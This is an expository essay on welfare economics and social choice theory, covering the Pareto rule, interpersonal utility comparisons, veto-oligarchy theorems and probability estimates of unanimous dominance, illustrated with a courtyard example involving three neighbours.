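# Acting only on unanimous improvements: the Pareto rule and what it leaves undecided

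## What does it mean to act only on unanimous improvements?

In welfare economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. Economists mostly use the idea to describe and compare outcomes, but a group can also use it as a decision rule, making a change only if it is a Pareto improvement on the status quo. A committee would behave in roughly this way if every member held a veto and used it against any personal loss.

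The rule needs very little information, which is a large part of its appeal. It uses only individual rankings. An individual ranking lists the options in one person's order of preference, with ties allowed, and doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Economists often write a ranking as a list of numbers and call the numbers "utility", but Lemieux (2006) explains in *Social Welfare, State Intervention, and Value Judgments* that only the order of the numbers means anything. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as scores of 1, 50 and 51.

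The notation x ≿ᵢ y means that person i finds option x at least as good as option y, and x ≻ᵢ y means that person i finds x strictly better. Option x dominates y if x ≿ᵢ y for every person i and x ≻ᵢ y for at least one. A more demanding version requires x ≻ᵢ y for every person. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), the Nobel lecture of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, gives the demanding version in the text and the first, more tolerant one in a footnote. Confusingly, economists call the Pareto principle "weak" when it requires society to prefer x only if everyone strictly prefers it, because accepting that principle commits a person to fewer judgements. The "strong" principle also applies when some people are indifferent and the rest strictly prefer x. "Dominance" without qualification means the tolerant version.

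A Pareto improvement is a move from one option to another that dominates it. An option is Pareto-efficient if no feasible option dominates it, and the Pareto set contains all the efficient options. The status quo is the option that stays in force if nobody approves a change. The Pareto filter is the policy of making a change only if it is a Pareto improvement on the status quo.

### Three neighbours and a courtyard

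Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo share a courtyard that is now a car park. They could turn it into a garden, a garden with lamps, or a playground, and the cost to each of them is the same whatever they choose.

Ada never goes out after dark, so she likes the two gardens equally. She ranks them above the playground and puts the car park last. Ben has small children and wants the playground most, then the lit garden, then the unlit one, then the car park. Cleo comes home late. She likes the lit garden best, then the car park, because at night she would rather cross an open space than a dark garden. She puts the playground last because of the noise.

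Four options make six pairs. The table gives each person's preference within each pair.

| Pair | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park or garden | garden | garden | car park | open |
| Car park or lit garden | lit garden | lit garden | lit garden | lit garden dominates |
| Car park or playground | playground | playground | car park | open |
| Garden or lit garden | no preference | lit garden | lit garden | lit garden dominates |
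| Garden or playground | garden | playground | garden | open |
| Lit garden or playground | lit garden | playground | lit garden | open |

Dominance settles two of the six pairs. The lit garden beats the car park even on the demanding version, because all three neighbours strictly prefer it. It beats the unlit garden only on the tolerant version, because Ada does not care about the lamps. In each of the other four pairs, a single dissenter prevents a result. A majority vote would settle all six pairs, ranking the lit garden first, the unlit garden second, the playground third and the car park last.

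The Pareto set here contains the lit garden and the playground. With the car park as the status quo, the filter allows only the change to the lit garden, and no change after that. If the courtyard had started as a playground, the filter would have kept it a playground permanently, although two of the three neighbours prefer either garden to it.

Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial ordering, meaning that it orders some pairs and leaves others unranked. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, treats Pareto's test as one case of a more general "dominance partial ordering", in which x ranks above y if it has more of at least one thing that matters and no less of any other. If size and rent are all that matter, a flat that is larger than another and costs no more to rent ranks higher. If it is larger but also more expensive, somebody has to decide how much rent a square metre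 is worth. In Pareto's case the things that matter are the fortunes of different people, so filling a gap means deciding how much Cleo's loss matters compared with the gains of Ada and Ben.

An open pair is different from a tie. If none of the neighbours minds whether the garden bench is blue or green, the two benches are equally good for everyone, and a coin toss can decide. The playground and the garden are incomparable because everybody cares which one is built, but some prefer the playground and others the garden. A small improvement can distinguish the two cases. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one should make it better than the other. Adding lamps improves the garden, since the lit garden dominates the unlit one. But the lit garden still doesn't dominate the playground, because Ben still prefers the playground, so the playground and the unlit garden were not equally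 good.

Treating open pairs as ties also produces odd results. The lit garden would tie with the playground, and the playground with the car park, yet the lit garden beats the car park. The Pareto extension rule, from the formal literature, treats open pairs as ties anyway so that every pair is ranked.

### Why anyone would stop at unanimity

Most people would want to go further in the courtyard case and ask how badly Cleo would suffer from the noise and how much Ben's children would gain. The utilitarian economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made such comparisons part of their method. Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writers such as Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou took the good of a community to be the sum of its members' utilities. On that view, any two options can in principle be compared by adding up the gains and subtracting the losses.

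Around 1900, Pareto and others undermined the method, which depended on measuring utility. They doubted that anyone could measure it, and they found that the theory of consumer behaviour worked just as well with rankings alone. In an example from Lemieux, one person trades an apple for another's orange. An observer can infer that each of them ranks what they received above what they gave up, but not which of them gained more, and economists don't need to know that to explain trade.

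The British economist Lionel Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) criticizes an argument for redistribution that, by his account, the great majority of English economists took as axiomatic. According to this argument, the more a person has of anything, including income, the less that person values one more unit of it. An extra pound would therefore mean less to a rich man than to a poor man, so moving a pound from rich to poor would raise total satisfaction, as long as production did not suffer.

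Robbins accepted the opening premise as a statement about how one person ranks the uses of goods, but he objected to extending it to comparisons between two people. To explain why somebody buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist needs to know that the buyer ranks the loaf above the other things sixpence would buy. The economist can also compare the buyer's order of preferences with the baker's. But the explanation does not require knowing whether the buyer gets more satisfaction from spending the sixpence than the baker gets from receiving it.

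Robbins then considered how two observers could resolve a disagreement. If they differ over whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch A choose. But if they differ over whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, no observation can settle the matter. A may claim to have more satisfaction at the margin, and B may claim the opposite. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that one could call this hateful but could not show that it was false. He concluded that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's involves a value judgement, is "essentially normative", and has no place in pure science.

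A summary on Econlib distinguishes two obstacles to weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The first is that any number for a single person's utility depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The second is that one person may feel things more intensely than another. The second would remain even if experiments yielded a dependable scale for Ben and another for Cleo, because an observer would still need a rate of exchange between the two scales before subtracting her loss from his gain.

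Without comparisons between people, economists cannot weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so they can approve only changes in which nobody loses. This is how unanimity became the only remaining test. According to Sen, a "new welfare economics" replaced the utilitarian kind from the 1940s onwards and used the Pareto comparison as its one basic criterion of social improvement. He also points out how much information economists had discarded, since a set of rankings with no comparison between persons is, for purposes of analysis, much like a set of ballot papers. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen says that someone who avoids the comparisons escapes a hard philosophical question but can no longer draw any interesting conclusion about inequality.

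Robbins claimed less than his reputation suggests. He accepted that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction may be convenient, for taxation as for law, and objected only to the pretence that science had established this. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in a later collection as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod on this question as very slender. A commentary in Mises Wire similarly disputes the belief that he ruled out interpersonal comparisons of utility as meaningless.

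Robbins also argued that no statement about what is the case yields, by itself, a statement about what ought to be. Even if economists could show that a policy raised total satisfaction, he wrote, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out. The same goes for a policy that everyone prefers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that Pareto's test is free of values. Even after we check, by asking them, that all three neighbours rank the lit garden above the car park, concluding that they should build it is a value judgement, though one that few people would resist.

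### Three separate claims

Writers on policy often treat three claims as one: that a Pareto improvement is good, that an efficient outcome is good, and that only Pareto improvements may be made. Each claim needs its own argument, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

The most widely accepted of these claims is that a Pareto improvement is better than what it replaces, though the claim has critics, including Sen. He accepts that Pareto's test would be beyond controversy if individual utilities were exactly what matters in judging a society, "no more and no less", but he denies that they are. Suppose the neighbours had promised the previous owner, now dead, to keep the courtyard open to cars. Even if all three prefer the lit garden, someone who thinks promises matter in themselves could still object to it.

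Efficiency is a property of a single outcome, while a Pareto improvement is a move between two, so moving from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one is not always a Pareto improvement. In the courtyard, the playground is efficient and the car park is not, but going from the car park to the playground is not a Pareto improvement because Cleo loses by it. The playground is efficient only because every alternative would be worse for somebody, in this case Ben. An outcome can meet that condition and still treat most people badly. Sen observes that much of later welfare economics considers only efficiency, and that the criterion takes no account of distribution. Robbins had already written that "equilibrium is just equilibrium," refusing to treat the outcome of free markets as good merely because it satisfied demand most fully, given everyone's valuations.

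The claim that only Pareto improvements may be made forbids all other changes. It does not follow from the claim that every change that helps somebody and harms nobody is good. That claim is compatible with many other changes being good too, including some that harm a few people slightly and help a great many, so a ban on them needs a further premise.

The impossibility of comparing gains with losses may be a reason to act only on unanimous improvements, and Lemieux, writing in a libertarian journal, comes close to using it as one. When the makers of electronic calculators gain and the makers of slide rules lose, he argues, nobody can say without a value judgement whether society is better off. He infers that the justification for all economic intervention by the state is questionable, because the state can only favour some people over others by its own arbitrary standards. He considers the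 usual response, which is to ask whether the winners could compensate the losers, but he too thinks that this involves value judgements.

This inference is flawed because not knowing which option is better gives no support to either, including the existing arrangement. If nobody can show that a playground would be better than the car park, nobody can show that it would be worse, or that the two are equally good. Keeping the car park suits Cleo at the expense of Ada and Ben, and economics without comparisons between people can't defend that result any better than its opposite.

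Anyone who wants to use the Pareto filter therefore needs a separate reason for favouring the status quo. They might hold that people have a right not to lose by other people's decisions, or that no official can be trusted to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. These moral and political premises do not depend on utility theory. Even with such a premise, the filter is only a condition that changes must meet. If two options both dominate the status quo, it admits either one and gives no way to choose between them.

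## What rule results if unanimity is the only ground for a social preference?

The Pareto filter compares each option only with the status quo. To compare any two options, a group needs a social ranking, and it has to decide how to handle pairs that dominance doesn't settle. The Pareto rule leaves these pairs unranked, while the Pareto extension rule treats them as tied.

Both rules take everyone's ranking and produce a relation R, where x R y means that x is socially at least as good as y. If x R y holds and y R x does not, society strictly prefers x. If both hold, society is indifferent, and if neither holds, the pair is unranked. "Society prefers" is only shorthand for the rule's output.

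Under the Pareto rule, x R y holds exactly when x ≿ᵢ y for every person i. Under the Pareto extension rule, x R y holds unless y dominates x. Under both rules, society strictly prefers x to y exactly when x dominates y. In the courtyard, both rank the lit garden above the car park. The extension rule ties the unlit garden and the playground, while the Pareto rule leaves them unranked.

### Ties that do not add up

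A smaller case with two people and three options shows why treating open pairs as ties gave an odd result in the courtyard. Person 1 ranks x first, then y, then z. Person 2 ranks z first, then x, then y.

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Pareto extension rule | Pareto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | x | x preferred | x preferred |
| y or z | y | z | indifferent | unranked |
| z or x | x | z | indifferent | unranked |

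A relation R is transitive if a R b and b R c always imply a R c. The extension rule violates transitivity here. It ranks y at least as good as z, and z at least as good as x. Transitivity would then require y to be at least as good as x, but society strictly prefers x to y.

The extension rule does satisfy a weaker requirement, quasi-transitivity, which applies only to strict preferences. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then everyone finds a at least as good as c and somebody finds it strictly better, so a dominates c. The Pareto rule is fully transitive but not complete, because it leaves some pairs neither ranked nor tied.

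A trader could exploit the ties. Suppose the two people jointly hold x and really are indifferent, as a group, between x and z and between z and y. They would not object to swapping x for z and then z for y. Since they strictly prefer x to y, they would then pay a little to swap y for x, and the trader could start again. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a consistency condition that rules out such cycles: if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from one option to another, society may not strictly prefer the last option in the chain to the first. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) point out in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* that the Pareto extension rule fails this condition and the Pareto rule meets it.

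### Why "indifferent" is the wrong word

Philosophers call the test with the courtyard lamps the small-improvement argument. The options y and z fail it in the same way as the unlit garden and the playground. Let y⁺ be y plus a small benefit for both people. Person 1 ranks x, y⁺, y, z, and person 2 ranks z, x, y⁺, y. Both people prefer y⁺ to y, but person 2 still prefers z to y⁺, so neither rule puts y⁺ above z.

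The improvement can also be large. In the original example, x already dominates y but still does not beat z. Person 1's gain could grow without limit without x beating z, as long as person 2 still preferred z.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this argument cannot distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than" and "equally as good as". Perhaps one career is neither better nor worse than another only because "better career" has no sharp boundary. The objection is serious when one person weighs two careers, but it matters less here because dominance has an exact definition. If both people have precise rankings, y⁺ definitely does not dominate z.

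A defender of the extension rule can also reject the premise that anything better than y must be better than whatever ties with y. People have intransitive indifferences. For example, a neighbour might not notice each extra decibel of playground noise but still mind thirty of them. But those ties arise because the differences are too small to notice, whereas under the extension rule z and y tie even when person 2 would lose a house in the move from z to y. If "socially indifferent" can cover that case, it means only that there is no unanimous judgement, not that the options are equally good.

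"Unranked" is more accurate, but it may also mislead by suggesting that no comparison is possible. Piggins and Salles (2007) discuss a planner who compares two states of a two-person society, each better for a different person. Following Sen, they argue that the planner may be able to rank the states even though the Pareto principle does not. The planner might know how much each person stands to gain or lose. Both Pareto rules exclude such information, so when the Pareto rule leaves two states unranked, this means only that unanimity alone cannot rank them. Sen, whose early theorem concerns the extension rule, later argued for allowing incomplete rankings in social choice, as in *The importance of incompleteness* (2018).

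### Four conditions that lead to unanimity

So far, unanimity has been the only ground for a social preference by definition, but this restriction also follows from conditions that don't state it. The argument starts from a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a procedure that turns any collection of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking. He showed that, with three or more options, modest-looking conditions permit only a dictatorship, in which the social ranking follows every strict preference of one person.

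Sen kept completeness and weakened transitivity to quasi-transitivity. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept transitivity and dropped completeness. The other four conditions are the same in both theorems.

Unrestricted domain requires the procedure to give a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including those in which people disagree.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks x against y. The Borda count breaks this condition. It adds up an option's positions in everybody's rankings and favours the lowest total. Suppose two people rank x, y, z and a third ranks y, z, x. Then x and y tie with five points each. If the third person moves z to the bottom, x has four points and beats y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

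Strong Pareto requires society to strictly prefer x to y whenever x dominates y, and to consider x at least as good as y whenever everyone does. A procedure that declares all options tied, whatever people prefer, violates this condition.

Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when people exchange rankings, for example when Ada adopts Ben's ranking and Ben adopts Ada's. This excludes dictators and weighted votes.

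Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and that every option counts as at least as good as itself. Sen proved that the Pareto extension rule is the only rule that meets the four conditions and always gives a complete, quasi-transitive relation. Weymark proved that the Pareto rule is the only rule that meets them and always gives a transitive relation, which need not be complete.

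Majority voting is absent because it can produce incoherent social preferences, even though it meets all four conditions. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Majorities of two to one then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Majority voting gave a sensible order from top to bottom in the courtyard example, but unrestricted domain requires a procedure to work for every set of rankings, including this one.

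### From a dictator to a group with vetoes

In 1969, the philosopher Allan Gibbard found why everyone ends up with a veto. His paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, appeared in a journal decades later (Gibbard 2014). It examines Frederic Schick's proposal to escape Arrow's result by allowing social indifference to be intransitive, as the Pareto extension rule does.

Gibbard's theorem assumes unrestricted domain, independence, a complete and quasi-transitive social relation, and only the weak Pareto principle, which applies when everyone has the same strict preference. Under these conditions there is exactly one oligarchy, a group such that society strictly prefers x to y whenever all its members do, and cannot strictly prefer y to x if even one member strictly prefers x to y. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any single deputy in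 the old Polish parliament to block a measure.

Weymark's proof is short. A group is decisive if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. By the weak Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Since the population is finite, there is a smallest decisive group, G. The rest of the proof shows that each member of G has a veto.

We first need to show that a group is decisive on all pairs if it can impose its preference on even one pair when everyone else has the opposite preference. To see why, suppose the group can impose x over y. Let its members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Society prefers x to y because the group can impose that preference, and prefers y to z because everyone does. By quasi-transitivity, society then prefers x to z. We haven't specified how the others rank x and z, and by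 independence the social preference between x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two options. The group can therefore impose x over z whatever the others prefer. Similar arguments extend the result to every other pair.

Now suppose some members of G strictly prefer x to y, but society strictly prefers y to x. Bring in another option, w. By independence its position cannot affect the social ranking of x and y, so w can go anywhere:

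- The members of G who prefer x to y rank x, then w, then y.
- The other members of G put w below both x and y.
- Everyone outside G puts w above both.

Every member of G prefers x to w, so society does too. Society also prefers y to x, by supposition, so quasi-transitivity makes it prefer y to w. Yet the only people who prefer y to w are the members of G who did not object to y. Everyone else has the opposite preference. By the preliminary result, those few members are decisive on every pair, and they form a smaller group than G, which was supposed to be the smallest. The supposition must be false, so an objecting member always prevents society from strictly preferring y. (If all of G objected, society would prefer x outright.)

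A small change to the argument produces the other results. In a complete relation, "society does not prefer y to x" means that x is at least as good as y, so when two members of the oligarchy disagree, the result is a tie. If the relation is transitive but may have gaps, the same steps exclude even "y is at least as good as x", because that and the preference for x over w would again put y above w. Disagreement between two members therefore leaves the pair unranked. If the relation must be both complete and transitive, no pair can be left unranked, so the oligarchy can have only one member, who is Arrow's dictator.

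Anonymity then implies that the oligarchy includes everyone. If it left someone out, swapping that person's ranking with a member's could not change the result, so replacing the member with the outsider would give a second oligarchy, and there can be only one.

Strong Pareto covers cases in which some members are indifferent. Without it, Ada's indifference to the lamps would leave a little room for a rule to decide by something other than preferences, such as the electricity bill. Weymark notes that the strong principle rules out even this.

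Gibbard thought the result "as embarrassing as Arrow's". In a companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), he called an oligarchy of this kind "vastly unsatisfactory". It is easy to agree when the oligarchy is three people out of a thousand. An oligarchy of everyone is at least fair between persons, but it can seldom decide anything. Weymark describes a trade-off between fairness and decisiveness, since spreading power over more people leaves more pairs of alternatives unranked.

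Giving up quasi-transitivity as well can still leave one person with extensive veto power. The least demanding of the usual coherence conditions is acyclicity, which forbids only cycles of strict preference. Blair and Pollak (1982) kept independence, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto, and required the social relation to be complete and acyclic. They proved that if there are more options than people, some individual can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that person can veto approaches one.

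Asking people how strongly they feel would not help either, so long as no one compares feelings between people. Weymark explains that the intensity of one person's preferences can matter only relative to a third option, as when the step from x to y is large compared with the step from y to z. Independence forbids using z to decide between x and y.

### What the rule chooses from a menu

A group usually ranks options in order to choose one. The best options on a menu are those at least as good as every other. Under the Pareto extension rule, these are exactly the options that nothing on the menu dominates, so the rule chooses the whole Pareto set. A finite menu always contains at least one such option, because repeatedly moving from an option to one that dominates it never leads back to an earlier option and so must end. Economists call a rule that always supplies a best option in this way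 a social decision function.

The Pareto rule needs a different criterion for choice. In the example, x and z are unranked, so neither is at least as good as everything else, but nothing is better than either of them. *Reason and justice* distinguishes optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative, from maximal options, which no alternative beats. The maximal options under the Pareto rule, here x and z, are the optimal options under the extension rule, so both rules allow the group to choose the same options.

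An option in the Pareto set for a large menu stays in the set for any smaller menu that contains it, since removing options cannot create a new one that dominates it. An option that is undominated on each of two menus is also undominated on the combined menu. Two subcommittees can each draw up a shortlist, and the full committee can choose from the shortlists without losing anything, provided each subcommittee passes on its whole shortlist and not just a single favourite. This works because some shortlisted option dominates each option the subcommittees strike out.

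The Pareto rules violate the standard condition that if a rule chooses both y and z from a small menu, it chooses both or neither from a larger menu containing them. They choose both when the menu is only y and z. When x is added, they still choose z but not y, because x dominates only y. The tie between y and z fails here as it did before, this time in what the rules choose.

The Pareto set can also include options that are nobody's favourite. If person 1 ranks x, w, z and person 2 ranks z, w, x, the compromise w is undominated, so it belongs in the set with x and z. Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, asked which conditions force a rule to choose the whole set when nobody ranks two options equally. For three options, three conditions are enough. The rule must never choose a dominated option, it must include each person's favourite, and it must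 satisfy balancedness. Balancedness means that if two people have x and y next to each other in their rankings, in opposite orders, and both switch x and y, the choice stays the same.

To see why these conditions force the whole set, suppose a rule leaves out an undominated option w. Then w is nobody's favourite. It can't be last for everyone either, so some person has it second, behind, say, x. Since x does not dominate w, another person prefers w to x, and that person must have w second and x last. Let both of them switch w and x. Now w is the first person's favourite, so the rule must choose it, but balancedness requires the choice to stay the same, which is a contradiction. Kelly needs one more condition for four options and two more for five or more. He describes the rule's choices as often too large to be desirable.

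An advantage of a large choice set is that people cannot gain by lying about their preferences. In the original example, person 1 would like to remove z and keep only x, but no false ranking can achieve this because z is person 2's favourite, so nothing can dominate it. Formally, under a definition that goes back to Kelly (1977), a lie succeeds only if every option in the new choice set is at least as good for the liar as every option in the old one, with at least one strict improvement. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, report that no such lie can succeed when the whole Pareto set is chosen, even if people may report ties.

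Other rules have trouble matching that without becoming indecisive. Brandt and colleagues consider rules that use only the number of people who prefer each option to each other option. If such a rule never chooses a dominated option and gives nobody a reason to lie, the set it chooses must always include at least one favourite of every voter. No rule that uses only the positions of options in people's rankings, as plurality voting does, can meet both conditions. These results are stronger because Kelly's requirement is what Brandt and colleagues call "rather weak". It ignores any lie whose benefit depends on how the group later picks one option from the set.

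### Near-unanimity and other ways out

In the theorems of Sen and Weymark, unanimity is the only ground for a social preference, but some of their conditions are open to dispute. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura 2006) replaces transitivity with Suzumura's consistency condition and allows gaps in the ranking. It keeps unrestricted domain, strong Pareto and anonymity, and strengthens independence to neutrality, which also requires that the names of the options not affect the ranking. If there are at least as many options as people, the Pareto rule is still the only rule that meets these conditions. If there are more people than options, a rule may also let a large enough majority override a few objectors.

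With m options, the supporters must outnumber the opponents by more than m − 1 to one. Four people choosing among three options could therefore accept a result of three to one. If a thousand people were choosing among ten options and nobody was indifferent, the supporters could override up to 99 objectors.

The threshold is easy to explain when no one is indifferent. Suppose the social preferences form a cycle. The cycle has at most m links, and fewer than one person in m opposes each link, so the opponents of all the links together number less than the whole population. At least one person must then agree with every link, and so prefer each option to the next all the way round. Individual rankings contain no cycles, so this is impossible, and the social preferences cannot form a cycle.

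The drawback is that the social relation may lose transitivity, and even quasi-transitivity. If two people rank x, y, z, one ranks z, x, y and one ranks y, z, x, a rule requiring a three-to-one majority ranks x above y and y above z but does not rank x against z, because the group splits evenly on them. Whether this matters is debatable. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete, and so need not be transitive, and that Suzumura's condition is enough.

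Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, are less impressed by supermajorities of this kind, because the required majority becomes impractically high with more than a few options. They think the Pareto rule may suit some small committees that value unanimity and can reach it, but not settings where conflicts are bound to arise. Their main objection is to independence. Suppose two people rank the options a, b, c and a third ranks them b, a, c. It seems reasonable to put a above b. Suppose instead that the three rankings are a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b. Two of the three people still prefer a to b, but the options now form a symmetrical circle. A rule that favours no person and no option, and avoids circles of strict preference, cannot put any option above another here. Independence requires the same ranking of a and b in both cases, so such a rule cannot put a above b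 in the first case either.

Holliday and Kelley propose to keep part of the independence condition. The size of a's advantage over b would depend only on how people rank those two, but how large an advantage society requires would depend on the rest of the rankings. Relaxing independence alone is not enough, because impossibility theorems return if the social relation must still meet demands close to Arrow's. An appendix to their paper covers oligarchy under one such weaker form of independence. Relaxing both independence and those demands allows several workable voting rules, some with fully transitive results, and none of them gives every voter a veto.

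## How often does one option beat another for everyone?

A group loses little by giving everyone a veto if its members usually agree. In the courtyard example, dominance settled two of the six pairs, but there were only three neighbours, and larger groups agree much less often. We can estimate how much less often by making the simple assumption that people's preferences are random.

Suppose that nobody is indifferent, that each person is equally likely to prefer x or y, and that their preferences are independent. Each preference is then like a fair coin toss. The probability that all n people prefer x is 1/2ⁿ, and the probability that they all prefer y is the same, so one option dominates the other with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This probability halves with each added person, from 1/2 for two people to 1/4 for three, 1/512 for ten and about one in 524,000 for twenty.

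By this reckoning, three neighbours should settle one and a half of their six pairs on average, slightly fewer than they did.

### How many options survive

A longer menu contains more pairs, so it offers more chances for one option to dominate another. O'Neill (1978), in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, worked out how many options remain undominated on average when n people have independent random rankings of m options:

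m − C(m,2)/2ⁿ⁻¹ + C(m,3)/3ⁿ⁻¹ − C(m,4)/4ⁿ⁻¹ + …

Here C(m,i) is the number of ways to pick i options from m, and the signs alternate until i reaches m.

The terms are easier to understand as counts. In any set of i options, each other person has a 1/i chance of putting the same option last as the first person does, so all n people agree on the worst with probability 1/iⁿ⁻¹. For i = 2, this is the dominance probability again. The formula starts with all m options and subtracts one for every pair in which one option dominates the other. If two options both dominate a third, this subtracts the third option twice, so the next term adds one back. Later terms correct in the same way for options dominated by more than two others.

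With three options and two people, the formula gives 3 − 3/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 undominated options. With three people it gives 3 − 3/4 + 1/9, about 2.36, and with five people 3 − 3/16 + 1/81, about 2.82. The table shows results for more than three options.

| Options on the menu | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 5.06 | 8.13 | 9.92 |
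| 1,000 | 7.5 | 29 | 157 | 765 |

For a menu of 1,000, the formula contains enormous terms that almost cancel, which makes it hard to evaluate on a computer. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2023) uses a step-by-step method instead. If we list the options in the first person's order, best first, only something higher on the list can dominate the option in place u. That option is therefore undominated if nothing above it is better for all the other people. With two people, it must be the second person's favourite among the first u options, which has probability 1/u, so the expected number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum grows very slowly, so two people can discard, on average, more than 99 per cent of a menu of 1,000. With ten people, the share is less than a quarter.

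Adding members to a group cannot make an undominated option dominated, provided that nobody is indifferent between options. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* If y beat x for everyone in the larger group, it would also have beaten x for everyone in the smaller one. The result can fail when someone is indifferent. Ada likes both gardens equally, so both are undominated for her alone. Ben prefers the lit garden, so once he joins her, it dominates the unlit one.

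### Twenty people and a thousand options

A menu of N options contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying by the dominance probability gives the expected number of dominating pairs for n people, N(N − 1)/2ⁿ. With 1,000 options, which form 499,500 pairs, the expected number is about 976 for ten people, 0.95 for twenty and 0.007 for twenty-seven.

Doubling the menu roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and adding two people cancels the increase. Dominance should therefore disappear when the number of people is about 2 log₂ N, where log₂ N is the number of doublings that turn 1 into N. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that it does, and that the change is abrupt. Suppose there are 2 log₂ N + c people and the menu grows. If c falls without limit, the number of dominated options grows without limit. If c rises without limit, the probability that any option is dominated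 goes to zero. If c stays fixed, the number of dominated options approaches a Poisson distribution (the usual description of how many rare events occur) with mean 2⁻ᶜ.

For 1,000 options, 2 log₂ N is 19.9, so a group of 20 people is almost exactly at the threshold. The Poisson approximation gives a roughly 40 per cent chance that no option dominates any other. The threshold is 40 people for a million options and 60 for a billion. A group of 100 would need about 2⁵⁰ options, or a million billion, to expect one dominating pair.

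A smaller group is enough to leave most options undominated. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, for large menus, the probability that a particular option is undominated rises from near zero to near one as the number of people passes ln N, the natural logarithm of the number of options. For 1,000 options that is about seven people, though the change is still gradual at this menu size. The probability is 0.16 with five people, 0.40 with seven and 0.77 with ten. Between ten and twenty people, most options are undominated but some are not.

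The Pareto filter lets a group move only to options that dominate the status quo. If a group of ten picks its status quo at random from 1,000 options, there is a 77 per cent chance that no option dominates it and the group cannot move. The average number of dominating options is still nearly one, because the other 23 per cent of cases have about four on average.

Unanimous improvements are more likely when the status quo is bad. Suppose everyone ranks the status quo below 90 per cent of the alternatives, and their rankings of the alternatives are otherwise independent. The probability that all n people prefer a randomly chosen alternative to the status quo is then 0.9ⁿ. With 1,000 alternatives, twenty people would find about 120 unanimous improvements on average. A hundred people would find an average of 0.03, so they would almost certainly have to keep the status quo, even though each of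 them ranks it in the bottom tenth.

### When nearly everyone is in favour

People who propose changes usually try to make them popular, so a coin toss is too pessimistic a model for a serious proposal. Suppose each person separately favours a change with probability 0.99. The probability that all of 100 people favour it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 people it falls to about 0.00004, because on average ten are against the change. For an even chance of unanimity among 1,000 people, each would have to favour the change with a probability of about 0.9993. For the same chance that a software update harms none of its billion users, the probability of harm to each user would have to be below one in a billion.

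The probability of unanimity depends heavily on whether people gain or lose separately. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to ten blocs of 100, and the members of a bloc always gain or lose together. Each person still has a 0.99 chance of being in favour, but unanimity now requires only ten independent outcomes to be favourable, so its probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If all 1,000 gain or lose together, it is 0.99.

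Interests can also be linked in a way that makes unanimity impossible. If a road always takes the land of exactly one household in a hundred, an observer who does not know the route would give each household a 0.99 chance of being in favour, yet somebody always loses. With 100 people or more, an individual probability of 0.99 is compatible with any probability of unanimity from zero to 0.99. Similarly, an opinion poll can show that 99 per cent of people support a kind of change without showing whether the remaining 1 per cent are spread over all such changes or concentrated in a few, and how many changes pass the filter depends on which is true.

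Partial agreement between people also greatly changes the coin-toss figures. Suppose each person's gain from replacing y with x is the sum of a random amount shared by the whole group and a random personal amount, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Everyone gains if the shared benefit is larger than every one of the n personal losses (counting a personal gain as a negative loss). Because the distribution is symmetric, the shared benefit and the n personal losses are n + 1 independent draws from it. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that everyone gains is 1/(n + 1). The probability that everyone loses is the same, so one option dominates the other with probability 2/(n + 1). For twenty people this is about one in ten, compared with one in 524,000 for independent coin tosses. For 1,000 people it is still about one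 in 500.

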